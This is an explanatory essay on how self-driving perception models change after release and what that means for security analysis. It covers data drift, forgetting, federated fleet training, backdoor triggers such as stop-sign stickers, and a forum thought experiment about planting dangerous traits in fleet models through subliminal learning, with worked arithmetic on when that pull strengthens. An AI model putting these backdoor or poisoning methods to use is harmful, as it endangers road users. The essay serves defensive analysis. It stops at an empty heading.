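# Security analysis of self-driving models that keep learning after deployment

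## Basic ideas about driving models that keep learning

A self-driving car interprets its surroundings with neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. One network may find vehicles and pedestrians in the camera image while another recognises traffic signs. A security analyst works out what an attacker could make such a network do and under which conditions. The analyst usually studies a network whose numbers stay fixed. If the manufacturer keeps training the network after release, conclusions about one version may be wrong for later ones.

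Suppose a manufacturer trains a traffic-sign model on photographs of sunny roads and installs it in a fleet of cars in June. In January, its engineers train the model further on photographs of signs in snow and send the new version to the same cars.

### Weights and the data behind them

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early study of tampered neural networks, describe a network as a function with adjustable parameters. The image enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Layer *i* takes the output of the layer before it, multiplies it by weights *w*, adds further numbers *b* (the biases), and applies a simple non-linear function φ:

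*a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ *a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ)

The last layer gives a probability for each class of sign, and the model predicts the most probable class. "The weights" usually means all the fitted numbers, including the biases.

Training is the search for good weights. Engineers supply labeled images and a loss function, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct label. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which should lower the total loss over the training images. If none of those images shows a stop sign half covered in snow, the model's answer for such a sign depends on how closely it resembles the images the model learned from. A released model's base distribution is the range of data it was trained on. For the sign model, this includes sunny roads and particular cameras, countries and times of day.

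### Data drift

Data drift is change over time in the data that a model encounters or trains on. The first snowfall, for example, changes the images that reach the cars but not the model's weights. *Few-Shot Self Reminder to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting* (Wen, Cao and Huang, 2018) gives traffic-sign recognition as a practical case, in which the sign classes stay the same while engineers gather images from one road condition after another.

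A recent experiment with other road objects gives an idea of how much detection can worsen when conditions change. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them, without further training, in bad weather and at night. The detection score for cars, buses, trucks and people fell by 16 to 24 per cent in snow, by 50 to 63 per cent at night, and by at most 3 per cent in fog. The drop also varied widely between objects. In snow, the score barely fell for cars but fell by 45 to 66 per cent for buses. The bus figure is rough because the snow images contained only 68 buses, and the test images came from a different collection than the training images, so weather was not the only difference. Still, an analyst could infer little from a single measure of data drift about whether a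 model still handles stop signs safely.

### Fine-tuning, continual learning and forgetting

In January the engineers fine-tune the model by continuing to train June's weights on the winter images. This moves the weights away from their values at release, a change called weight drift.

Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025), in *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*, measured the effect of such an update on a model that assigns every pixel of a road scene to a class such as road or car. They scored the model by the overlap between predicted and true regions. After training on scenes in ideal conditions, it scored 61.53 on scenes of that kind. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture of night, snow, rain and fog scenes. It scored 61.80 on the new scenes, slightly better than a model trained only on bad conditions, but its score on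 scenes in ideal conditions fell to 41.60.

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier learning caused by training on new data. It happens because the same weights serve both kinds of scene, and the loss function in the second round of training covers only the new images, so it doesn't penalize changes that ruin performance on the old ones. The network had enough capacity for both kinds of scene, since a single model that Muralidhara and colleagues trained on all the data together scored above 61 on each. Joint training requires the manufacturer to keep all its old data and pay for a complete retraining each time.

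Continual learning is meant to avoid that expense by training one model on a sequence of new data without starting again from scratch. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) sorts the usual protections against forgetting into three types. Rehearsal mixes earlier examples into the new training, regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered before, and architectural methods add new capacity for new tasks. These protections can work poorly, as in the road-scene experiment, where rehearsal with artificially generated pictures left the old-scene score at 29.94, well below that of plain fine-tuning.

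The sign model is a case of domain-incremental learning, in which the classes stay the same and the conditions vary. *One-Shot Domain Incremental Learning* (Esaki, Koide and Kutsuna, 2024), from a Toyota research laboratory, considers an extreme version in which a test drive turns up one unfamiliar type of stop sign and the engineers must update the model from a single picture. The researchers simulated this by adding one truck to the "automobile" class of a standard set of small photographs and training on it together with 1,000 stored older pictures. Accuracy on the old classes dropped from 95.5 to 49.4 per cent, and recognition of trucks got worse too. With 1,000 truck pictures, accuracy was about 94 per cent on both. The researchers traced the damage to batch normalisation, a step inside the network that keeps running averages of the signals passing through it. The single truck picture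 had skewed those averages. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a small update makes a small change, and a record of a model's weights should also include these stored averages.

Online learning is continual learning in which the model is updated soon after new data arrives. *CLaaS* (2026) defines it more strictly, as learning from a stream of observations and sampling each one only once. A January release of the sign model is continual learning but hardly online. A car that adjusted its own sign model during every drive would be learning online, and it would produce new versions faster than anyone could examine them. An analyst has to establish how the manufacturer actually updates each vehicle.

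### Seeds, initial weights and checkpoints

People often use "the same seed" loosely for any common origin of two models, but this covers three different things, which differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker.

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training. Mahin and colleagues set it to 42 for data handling, the starting state of their models and the optimisation. The initial weights are the much larger set of numbers that the random generator produces from the seed for a particular network design. Before training, the sign model cannot tell a stop sign from a tree. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, and a pretrained checkpoint is one that has already been through some training. June's release is a checkpoint, and normally every car in the fleet receives the same one. Someone who knew only the seed would still need the manufacturer's code,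 data and computing power to reproduce that checkpoint.

Two models have a shared start if their training continued from the same initial weights or the same checkpoint. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compares networks fine-tuned from a common pretrained checkpoint with networks trained from random weights. The fine-tuned networks ended closer together, measured by straight-line distance across all their weights. On a collection of real photographs, two fine-tuned networks ended 193 units apart, while two networks trained from random weights ended 815 apart. The difference was much smaller on chest X-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255. The fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes.

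The researchers then blended the weights of two networks in varying proportions. Blends of two fine-tuned networks still worked, but blends of two networks trained from scratch performed badly at intermediate proportions, even when both had started from identical random weights. So a common checkpoint, which is the relevant case for a fleet, ties models together far more closely than common initial weights do, at least in these image tasks.

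Starting two models differently does not guarantee that they are independent, however. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. Earlier theory suggested that the two models must share initial weights for this to happen. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) separately varied the initial weights, the data order, the training data and the checkpoint, and found that transfer does not require shared initial weights, data order or data. Those experiments used language models, so they do not show whether driving models behave the same way.

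### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

In data poisoning, an attacker gets chosen examples into a model's training data. The attacker may simply want to make the model worse at everything. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2025) distinguishes this from a backdoor, an implanted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present and leaves the model's general performance intact.

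In the standard illustration, Gu and colleagues trained a network to sort American traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, and poisoned some of the training data so that a sticker the size of a Post-it note became a trigger. With a yellow square as the sticker, the network classified 90.3 per cent of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. Two other stickers had success rates of about 94 per cent. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

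Ordinary testing is a poor defence against backdoors because the test images do not contain the trigger. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3 per cent for the network with the yellow-square backdoor and 90.0 per cent for a network without a backdoor. Accuracy fell more on speed-limit signs, from 88.3 per cent to 82.9 per cent with the yellow-square backdoor and to 76.3 per cent with a backdoor triggered by a picture of a bomb. A tester might have noticed these drops by comparing the network with one that had no backdoor, but the buyer of a finished model seldom has one for comparison.

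A backdoor is an error that an attacker has put into the model. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input altered slightly to exploit an error that an honestly trained model already has, and precise knowledge of the weights helps the attacker find such an error. An analyst can measure the attack success rate on the same marked signs again after the January update and after each later one. The backdoor's survivability is the number of clean updates (those without poisoned data) through which this rate stays above a chosen threshold.

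### Three things called sub-networks

Researchers trying to locate a behaviour in a network often refer to a "sub-network". The term has at least three meanings in this literature, and a result about one does not carry over to the others.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018), a sub-network is a sparse set of weights that can be trained alone. Frankle and Carbin trained a full network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained them again. Sub-networks with 10 to 20 per cent of the original weights, or fewer, matched the full network's accuracy. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, a sub-network with 21 per cent of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster with its initial values than with new random ones, and was half a percentage point more accurate. The advantage in accuracy grew as they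 deleted more weights. Repeating this with the sign model would require the initial weights from before June's training, which the released checkpoint does not contain.

Guo and colleagues study a group of neurons that stays stable while the rest of the network changes. They trained an image classifier on five tasks in turn. After the first task, they chose 200 neurons that were important to it and 200 others at random. Over the later tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, against 0.36 for the random ones. They did not train the important neurons alone, and nothing suggests that these neurons would work on their own. The training method also protects earlier learning, so plain fine-tuning might leave fewer neurons undisturbed. In the sign model, January's update would hardly change such a group.

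The third meaning applies to the supernet, a network that contains many selectable sub-networks with shared weights. *Once-for-All* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2019) builds one from five units. Each unit can run with two, three or four layers, and each layer can have one of three widths and one of three filter sizes, which gives nine variants. A unit therefore has 9² + 9³ + 9⁴ = 7,371 possible forms, and five units have 7,371⁵, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. All these sub-networks use the same 7.7 million stored parameters and run without retraining.

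Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), in *VillainNet*, describe how a car might use this for sign detection. In a storm the car drives slowly, so it has time for a large, accurate configuration that takes longer to compute. In sunshine it drives faster and switches to a lighter one. They also show that an attacker can confine a backdoor almost entirely to a chosen configuration. An analyst who tested the sign model only in its sunny-weather configuration could miss a backdoor in the storm configuration.

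### What the analyst has to settle

Suppose an attacker obtained the June checkpoint and searched for stickers that mislead the model, or an auditor studied it and certified that none of a long list of stickers did. By February, the cars run different weights, trained on data that neither of them saw. The analyst has to find out how much of what they learned still applies, because drift can invalidate the auditor's findings as well as the attacker's.

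Suppose instead that the June model already contained a backdoor. The January update, which had no poisoned images, may have erased it through the same forgetting that worsens performance on sunny roads. The evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues saw ordinary backdoors fail after two or three new tasks, but Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor in a model trained on American signs still did some damage after the model was retrained on Swedish signs. The analyst must therefore also determine whether drift removes an existing backdoor.

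## Finding out how a vehicle's model changes after release

In the sign-model example, the manufacturer does all the training and sends every car the same new weights. It could instead have the cars do part of the training and send back only the changes to their weights, or let each car adjust its own model and keep the result. It can also alter a car's behaviour by changing the map or the settings and leaving the weights alone. An analyst needs to know which of these methods a company uses for each model in the car, because they differ in how often the weights change and in whether findings from one car apply to the whole fleet.

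### Central retraining and over-the-air release

In central retraining, cars record sensor data and the company collects some of it. Engineers or automated tools select useful scenes and label them. The company then trains a new version of the model, tests it and sends it to the cars wirelessly in an over-the-air update. The cars run the model but don't train it. *Federated Fleet Learning*, a project description from AI Sweden, the country's national centre for applied AI, describes this as the typical arrangement for autonomous vehicles today.

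Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, trains and updates its driving models. Waymo first trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car. It then trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce what each teacher does, a step called distillation, and installs the student in its vehicles. An automated evaluator called the Critic searches the driving logs for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains on them, and tests the new version in a simulator, where the Critic checks the fix. The company deploys the new version only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo also trains the driving model by trial and error in the simulator, so some changes to the model's weights come from simulated driving.

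Software therefore does much of the first selection of training data. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the Critic processes millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles, which leaves engineers free to work on the most complex cases. The Critic is itself a trained model. If Waymo changes it, the kinds of scenes that enter the training data may change, even if the roads stay the same.

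How often the weights change is harder to establish. Waymo (2023) wrote that its software updates "come out like clockwork" and improve driving across the entire fleet. That suggests a regular schedule, but an update doesn't necessarily contain new weights. Between releases, all cars with the same software version should run the same model. During a rollout, old and new versions can be on the road together.

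People can stop a central update before any car receives it. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria, a steering committee and a Safety Board. The company applies this review before major changes, including safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle types. An analyst should ask who decides which updates are safety-relevant, and on what grounds. A retrained sign model would surely qualify. A small change to the Critic might not, even though it could affect every later round of training.

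Waymo does not say in its account whether each new student model starts from the previous one's weights, and much of the later analysis depends on this. If it does, the two versions share a starting point. If Waymo instead distils a fresh student from a new teacher, the versions may have little in common beyond the network design and some of the data. The distance between their weights would then be a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour had changed, given the distances that Neyshabur and colleagues measured between separately trained networks. The starting point can also depend on an outside supplier. Waymo trained one component, which interprets unusual scenes, using Google's general-purpose model Gemini, so a change of Gemini version could give that component a different starting point.

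### Federated learning

In federated learning, a central server sends the current weights to a group of participants, called clients, which may be cars. Each client trains its copy on its own recordings and returns the change in its weights, while the images stay where they are. The server combines the changes, sends out the new weights and begins another round. A common rule is a weighted average:

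*w*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *w* + Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) Δₖ

Here *w* stands for the weights at the start of the round, Δₖ for the change that client *k* returned, *n*ₖ for the number of examples that client trained on, and *n* for the total number of examples across all clients. If one car trained the sign model on 300 snowy pictures and another on 100 rainy ones, the first car's change would count three times as much as the second car's.

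Training in the car is appealing partly because a car produces more data than it can send. Cherukuri, Sha and Huang (2025), in *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate that an autonomous vehicle produces 20 to 40 terabytes a day and that a fast mobile connection carries perhaps 4 megabits per second per vehicle. At that rate, uploading one day's 20 terabytes would take more than 15 months. Central training is more practical than this comparison suggests, because a company can upload only the scenes it wants. Privacy and data-export laws are a stronger reason to leave the images in the car.

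If the images stay in the car, the car has to choose its own training scenes and label them. In AI Sweden's *Contributing to future road safety with annotations on the edge* (2022), staff at Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software, explained that most of their driving tasks needed labels from skilled people, and that they could not count on a car's occupants to follow the labelling guidelines. The detailed labels in the *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023), for example, cover traffic signs, the road surface and objects up to 245 metres away. A car that labelled its own pictures with its current model could train on that model's mistakes.

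The shared model changes every round. In synchronous federated learning, the server waits for all or most of the clients before combining their contributions. In asynchronous federated learning, it adds each contribution as it arrives, so the weights may change many times in the time one synchronous round would take. The cars' copies diverge during training and match again when they receive the new shared weights. An analyst must find out whether a car drives with its newly trained copy or with the last version the company approved. If it drives with the approved version, people can stop an update, as in central retraining, but they cannot inspect the images used to train it.

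Cherukuri and colleagues studied this arrangement by simulating cars that all started from the same state, using a powerful data-centre processor. In a real car, training would compete for memory and power with the programs that perceive the road, plan the route and control the vehicle. The researchers note that accurate object detection alone can use hundreds of watts.

Some suppliers to car manufacturers use federated learning in production, though not in the cars themselves. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes a system with a server in Japan and two clients, which are training systems in data centres. The system lets NVIDIA train one model on data from several countries when the law restricts moving that data abroad. NVIDIA had run it for over a year, with about 30 data scientists using it, and had released a dozen models. Most performed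 as well as locally trained models or better. In one example, a model trained only in the United States could recognise a road sign as a whole, while the federated model also read the separate labels "80" and "12" on it.

NVIDIA's server takes updates from one client at a time, in rotation, instead of averaging the clients' changes. This resembles continual learning on one country's data after another, and the model might favour whichever country came last. An analyst should therefore ask for the order of training as well as the list of countries. An analyst also can't tell where the training took place from the word "federated" in a manufacturer's answer.

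Newer research methods combine what the clients have learned without averaging their weights. In *FedE2E* (2026), clients trained complete driving models separately, and a server distilled these into a single model, which was tested in simulated towns. The server needed its own driving data for distillation, and the choice of data affected the result. Using that data to recalibrate the stored batch normalisation averages before combining the models raised the driving score by 3.03 points. Giving more weight to features on which the clients' models agreed added another 1.39 points and reduced the score's standard deviation from 1.25 to 0.23. So even when every client keeps its images private, whoever runs the server may still influence the final model by choosing the server's data.

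The method in *FedADAS* (2026) uses no common weights. Each vehicle sets up a model to suit its own computer and shares only the model's outputs. The server combines these into target answers, which each vehicle then uses to train its model further on a public dataset. The task was to recognise a yawning driver, which is far less demanding than driving. But if a manufacturer used this method to recognise road signs, its cars could learn from one another without starting from the same model, and an analyst could not treat any one car's model as the fleet's.

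### Adaptation inside a single vehicle

A car could also train its own model without sharing the result. It would record a scene, compute a loss from a label or a substitute, adjust its weights and drive with the new version. The car's software would choose the training data. The weights might change during or after every trip, and the models in a car in Kiruna and a car in Malmö would grow further apart for as long as both kept learning. An engineer could set limits in advance or restore the released checkpoint after a fault, but nobody would review each change before the car used it.

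Researchers are interested in adapting models to individual vehicles because driving conditions differ so much from place to place. *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* (2026) proposes that each vehicle adapt a large general model to its own sensors and tasks, while vehicles fine-tune parts of it together. *FedCKA* (2026) proposes personalising some layers of a 3D object-recognition model and sharing the rest. An analyst of such a fleet could examine the shared layers once but would have to sample the personalised ones from many cars. A finding about the shared layers might still not hold for the whole network, because the output depends on both sets of layers.

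Batch normalisation allows a less obvious form of adaptation. A car could leave its trained weights alone but update the batch normalisation layers' stored averages from its camera images. The manufacturer might truthfully say that the car does no training, even though the model's outputs could change. The analyst should ask whether any number inside the network changes while the car is in use.

### Changes to maps and settings

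Waymo's cars use detailed maps as well as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Waymo treats the map as one more input and says that an AI-driven mapping system continuously updates it. If a correction removed a stop sign from the map, the sign-recognition model would still produce the same output for the same picture, but the car might approach the junction differently.

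The mapping system and the people who run it select the data for map corrections. These corrections don't change the model's weights, but two cars may behave differently because they hold different maps. A person could check each correction before release, but this would be difficult if corrections were automatic and frequent. Waymo's deployment review covers safety-relevant software updates, and an analyst should ask whether those include map corrections.

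Settings can have a similar effect. Cars with the same network design may have different control gains, which determine how strongly the car responds to an error in its speed or position. Switching between a supernet's sub-networks is also a change of setting. Waymo's cars also have a separate onboard layer that checks every path the driving model proposes and can block one that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based, so it is another model with its own version. If Waymo loosened the layer's limits, a car might carry out a manoeuvre that the layer would previously have blocked. Matching weights therefore don't guarantee matching behaviour, and a security analysis should also record the versions of the map, the settings and the checking layer.

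### Whether any production car trains on board

No production vehicle is publicly known to train its own driving model on board, and the technology has been described as unfinished. This evidence does not rule out that a manufacturer is doing it privately.

In the process Waymo describes, its driver learns between releases. The company trains and tests a new version outside the cars, which receive it after a safety review. No step in this account has a car changing its own weights, although Waymo does not expressly rule out training on board. Its publicity can give the opposite impression because it says the driver is "constantly learning", which sounds like online learning.

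An analyst needs each company's own account of its data selection, release schedule and approvals, because these may differ between companies. Waymo operates its own taxis, while Tesla sells cars to private owners, who may install an update late. Wayve supplies driving software to carmakers, so both Wayve and the carmaker may have a say in each release. Chinese makers have to train under China's limits on sending data abroad.

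Swedish industry has been unusually open about how far training in cars has come. In 2022, Zenseact trained its models on data from its own development cars and regarded the much larger number of sold cars as an untapped resource. In January 2023, it joined Volvo Cars and AI Sweden in a project to make training in vehicles practical. AI Sweden's list of expected results includes the computing and storage requirements for such training in "the next-generation automotive platform". The project period ended in March 2026. A successor, described in AI Sweden's *Continuous, active Federated Learning for data streams*, runs until June 2027. Its researchers want models to learn from data as it arrives, because cars have too little storage to keep large datasets for repeated training. They still have to assess how much a small model in a car forgets when it learns something new, and how to handle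 data drift.

*Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, introduces the institute's joint study with Zenseact. The study looks at how cars can detect obstacles and other road users with cameras, train models together without sending images to a data centre, and pass knowledge from one generation of cars to the next. It explores a possible method and does not show that customers' cars already train this way.

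A new generation of car may have different cameras or a different computer, and the old weights may not fit its network. RISE's *DREAM*, a two-year project with Zenseact, AI Sweden and the software company Scaleout, is investigating distillation as a solution. The new model would have different weights, and perhaps a different design, but would have learned its behaviour from the old one, possibly including some of its faults. An analyst who compared only the weights might wrongly conclude that the two models were unrelated. The project also aims to train mainly on unlabelled data, which would ease Zenseact's labelling problem.

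RISE's *DART* is a one-year project with Zenseact and the team behind NVIDIA's federated software. It concerns training models across organisations that do not want to share raw data. As with NVIDIA's own system, a company could adopt this approach without training models in its cars.

### Questions for the manufacturer

The analyst should ask these questions separately about each model in the car, because a company may retrain its traffic-sign model centrally while another component adapts on board. The answers are more useful if records support them, such as a dated list of releases and digital fingerprints of the weights from several cars (short codes that change if any weight changes).

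| Question | What the answer decides |
|---|---|
| Can any weight or stored average change between releases? | If not, the analyst can examine each release once. If so, one car's model is only a sample, and the analyst must measure how far the cars have moved apart. |
| Did this version continue from the previous weights, or did the company train or distil a new model? | Continued training gives the versions a shared start, so the analyst must test whether an attacker who knows the old weights still benefits. A new model calls for fresh tests of behaviour, including behaviour it may have learned from a teacher. |
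| Which data and random choices did earlier conclusions rely on, and which have changed? | The analyst must recheck any conclusion that assumed the old data, seed or training order. |
| Did the training include old examples or protect old weights? | If so, the analyst must check whether the protection against forgetting also preserves a backdoor. If not, the backdoor may fade sooner, and the analyst should measure its survivability. |
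| Who or what selects and labels the data? | If cars or automated tools do, the analyst must examine whether an outsider could get poisoned examples through. |
| Can the car switch between sub-networks? | If so, the analyst must test each configuration the car can use. |
| Who can stop an update, and can the cars return to an earlier version? | The answer shows where a new analysis could still prevent harm, which matters when setting the points at which to repeat it, alongside any legal duties. |

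Suppose the sign model's manufacturer says that nothing changes between releases, that training for the January version continued from the June weights, and that engineers mixed some sunny pictures into the winter training. The analyst can then examine one copy of the January model for the whole fleet. But someone who obtained the June weights may still have an advantage, and the sunny pictures may have helped preserve a backdoor. If the manufacturer will not say how it made the January version, the analyst should allow for both possibilities and test for an attacker who knows the June weights.

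## Judging an attacker who knows the fleet's starting weights

An attacker with a copy of the sign model's June weights can use it to search for inputs that fool the model. *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more ambitious attack. The attacker trains the copy until it behaves dangerously, then exposes the cars to harmless-looking images, hoping that learning from them will make the cars' models more like the malicious copy. The post suggests that related networks are easy to make more alike because they share a trainable core (Frankle and Carbin's lottery tickets) and because blends of their weights still work (mode connectivity). It is a thought experiment and reports no tests.

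### The scenario and the objection to it

The scenario works only if all of these assumptions hold:

- The company trains one large network and installs the same weights in every car.
- Each car keeps learning from the video it records, and its own model supplies the training targets.
- The cars regularly send their changes to the company, which combines them and sends out an updated model.
- The attacker has the starting weights, can train a copy of them and can observe how it behaves.
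- The attacker's images enter the cars' training data and keep their effect after passing through the camera and the perception software.
- On those images, the car's outputs are close to the malicious model's.
- Many small updates add up over weeks without the company noticing.

According to the post, the attack "requires several dumb things to happen in a specific sequence" and its effect probably would not survive the perception software. The post also mentions stealing the random seed, but the attacker needs the weights themselves. No production car is publicly known to train its driving model on board.

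A commenter objected that a continually learning car keeps drifting from the base distribution as it takes in data from places the attacker's copy never encountered, so the two models may stop being closely related. One reply was that drift may mainly change some parameters while the effect is in others, in the network's early layers. Another was that the core sub-networks reflect basic properties of the task and could hardly change without catastrophic forgetting. Neither reply included measurements from a drifting model, so an analyst has to look at the research on subliminal learning itself.

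### How a trait passes from teacher to student

Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. In their main experiment, they instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers. A student that started as a copy of the same model trained on the remaining numbers and afterwards named the owl as its favourite animal more often. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23 to 38 per cent of the number data and that every student trained on 10,000 of the surviving examples. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning.

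The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a teacher that preferred cats and Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with downloadable weights. The model named the cat in 3.1 per cent of its answers before training and in 91.1 per cent after training on the teacher's numbers. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such preference, named it in 2.9 per cent.

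The effect is also inconsistent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Cloud and colleagues found it in Qwen2.5-7B only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The effect also failed across different base models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the original study, reports that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

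Another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments is closer to the sign model because it uses a small image classifier. The network has ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns the digits from labelled images. The student starts from the same random weights and learns to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, without ever training on a digit or a label. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this experiment 100 times. The students classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 26 to 76 per cent. Guessing would give about 10 per cent.

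Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the direction of the student's first step. Suppose that both models start from the same weights and that training then moves the teacher by a small offset Δ. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A small training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights in proportion to

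*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

as Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the result. The product of this step with Δ is proportional to the squared length of *J*Δ, which cannot be negative. So the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever inputs it trains on, unless its outputs on those inputs are blind to the teacher's change.

The theorem applies only when the two models start from the same weights, the student trains on the teacher's outputs, and the teacher has stayed close to those starting weights. It covers one small step, because a long one can overshoot. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) shows that a step changes the squared distance to the teacher by the step's squared length minus twice its dot product with the offset from student to teacher. The theorem does not establish how strong the trait will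 become or whether later steps will continue in the same direction.

Kitkana and Arora measured those later steps in the digit experiment. On 78 per cent of them, copying the spare outputs also moved the student towards better digit recognition. The direction that copied the outputs was almost perpendicular to the one that improved recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions. That slight agreement accounted for the whole effect. When the researchers removed it from each step, the student copied the spare outputs just as well but classified only 10 per cent of the digits correctly. A proposed defence, which holds the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training, lowered accuracy only from 55 to 49 per cent. A small but steady agreement can therefore matter over a long enough training run.

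### What drift does to the pull

An invented model with two weights shows how drift enters the theorem. Suppose the first weight controls the dangerous trait and the second controls something unrelated, such as how the model handles snow. Both models start at (0, 0), and the attacker moves the teacher to (0.1, 0). The student's step is

step = *M*(teacher − student), with *M* = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

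Here *M* stands in for *J*ᵀ*J*. Its entries of 0.5 mean that a mismatch in one weight also moves the other. If the car has meanwhile learned about snow, its second weight is no longer zero.

| Student's drift | Teacher − student | Next step | Movement along the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0.05) | +0.1 |
| (0, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.05, −0.05) | +0.05 |
| (0, 0.4) | (0.1, −0.4) | (−0.1, −0.35) | −0.1 |

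A drift of 0.1 halves the pull towards the trait, 0.2 would cancel it, and 0.4 reverses it. This supports the commenter, since the theorem's guarantee no longer holds once the student has left the shared start. But drift doesn't always help the defender. If the car had drifted the same distance in the opposite direction, to (0, −0.4), the pull would have tripled to +0.3. An analyst who knows only how far a model has moved cannot tell whether the pull has reversed or tripled.

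The first step also doesn't determine where the student ends up. If the student at (0, 0.4) keeps taking full steps towards the teacher, its trait weight first moves away from the trait, to −0.1, then goes to 0.075, 0.05 and 0.094, and eventually settles at the teacher's value of 0.1. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves a related result for a linear student that starts with all its weights at zero. The student recovers the teacher's weights exactly if there are at least as many training examples as weights, and otherwise recovers only the part of them that the examples determine.

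In a real car, ordinary road scenes would also pull on the weights. Suppose they pull towards (0, 0.4) through the same *M*, and the attacker's images make up 1 per cent of the training. The student settles at the average of the two targets, weighted by their shares of the training, so its trait weight ends at 0.001 instead of 0.1. In the long run, the attacker's share of the training data may therefore matter more than the car's drift. In a real network, *M* also changes as the weights move, and ordinary scenes may constrain the trait less than in this example.

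Drift protects a fleet only against an attacker with an old copy of the weights. If the attacker obtains the drifted weights and builds a new teacher from them, the teacher and student again share a starting point, and the first step is again +0.1 along the trait. A manufacturer that sends the same new weights to every car also gives the attacker many places to find them.

The forum post suggests adding heavy random noise to the weights of cars that learn online. In the two-weight model, noise centred on zero would make individual steps erratic but would not change where the weights end up on average.

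### Whether the models must share a start

The digit experiment gives the clearest support for the view that teacher and student must share initial weights. In Li and colleagues' version, students that shared the teacher's initial weights reached 75.16 per cent accuracy, while students with different initial weights reached 9.52 per cent, which is no better than guessing. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that this is necessary, because a bias changes the teacher's numbers in an essentially arbitrary way and only a student with the same internal structure can recover the bias from those changes.

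*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that transfer can occur without shared initial weights but is weaker. The researchers trained small Pythia language models on teachers' numbers and counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students met this test, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had the same initial weights but were pretrained on their data in a different order, the figures were 47 per cent and 6.0 points. When both the initial weights and the order differed, they were 19 per cent and 0.8 points, although one student gained 61.1. The strongest results between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's command of language.

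Starting from the same weights therefore gave the attacker a large advantage in that setting. It gave no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of a finished list of numbers. The researchers also tried this method on 30 pairings of different models, and the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of them. If an attacker can supply such detailed targets, keeping the starting weights secret may not protect the fleet.

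The same study includes the closest test of the commenter's objection. The researchers took 13 checkpoints from one model's training run, between 75,000 and 143,000 steps, and paired a teacher built on each with a student built on each. Teachers built on the 85,000-step checkpoint gave later checkpoints a stronger preference than they gave the 85,000-step checkpoint itself, so tens of thousands of further training steps had not protected the student. However, the later checkpoints had continued training on the same body of text. When a car moves from sunny roads to snow, both its weights and the kind of data it learns from change, and this experiment cannot show whether the new data would weaken the teacher's influence.

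### How much data the transfer needs and how easily it breaks

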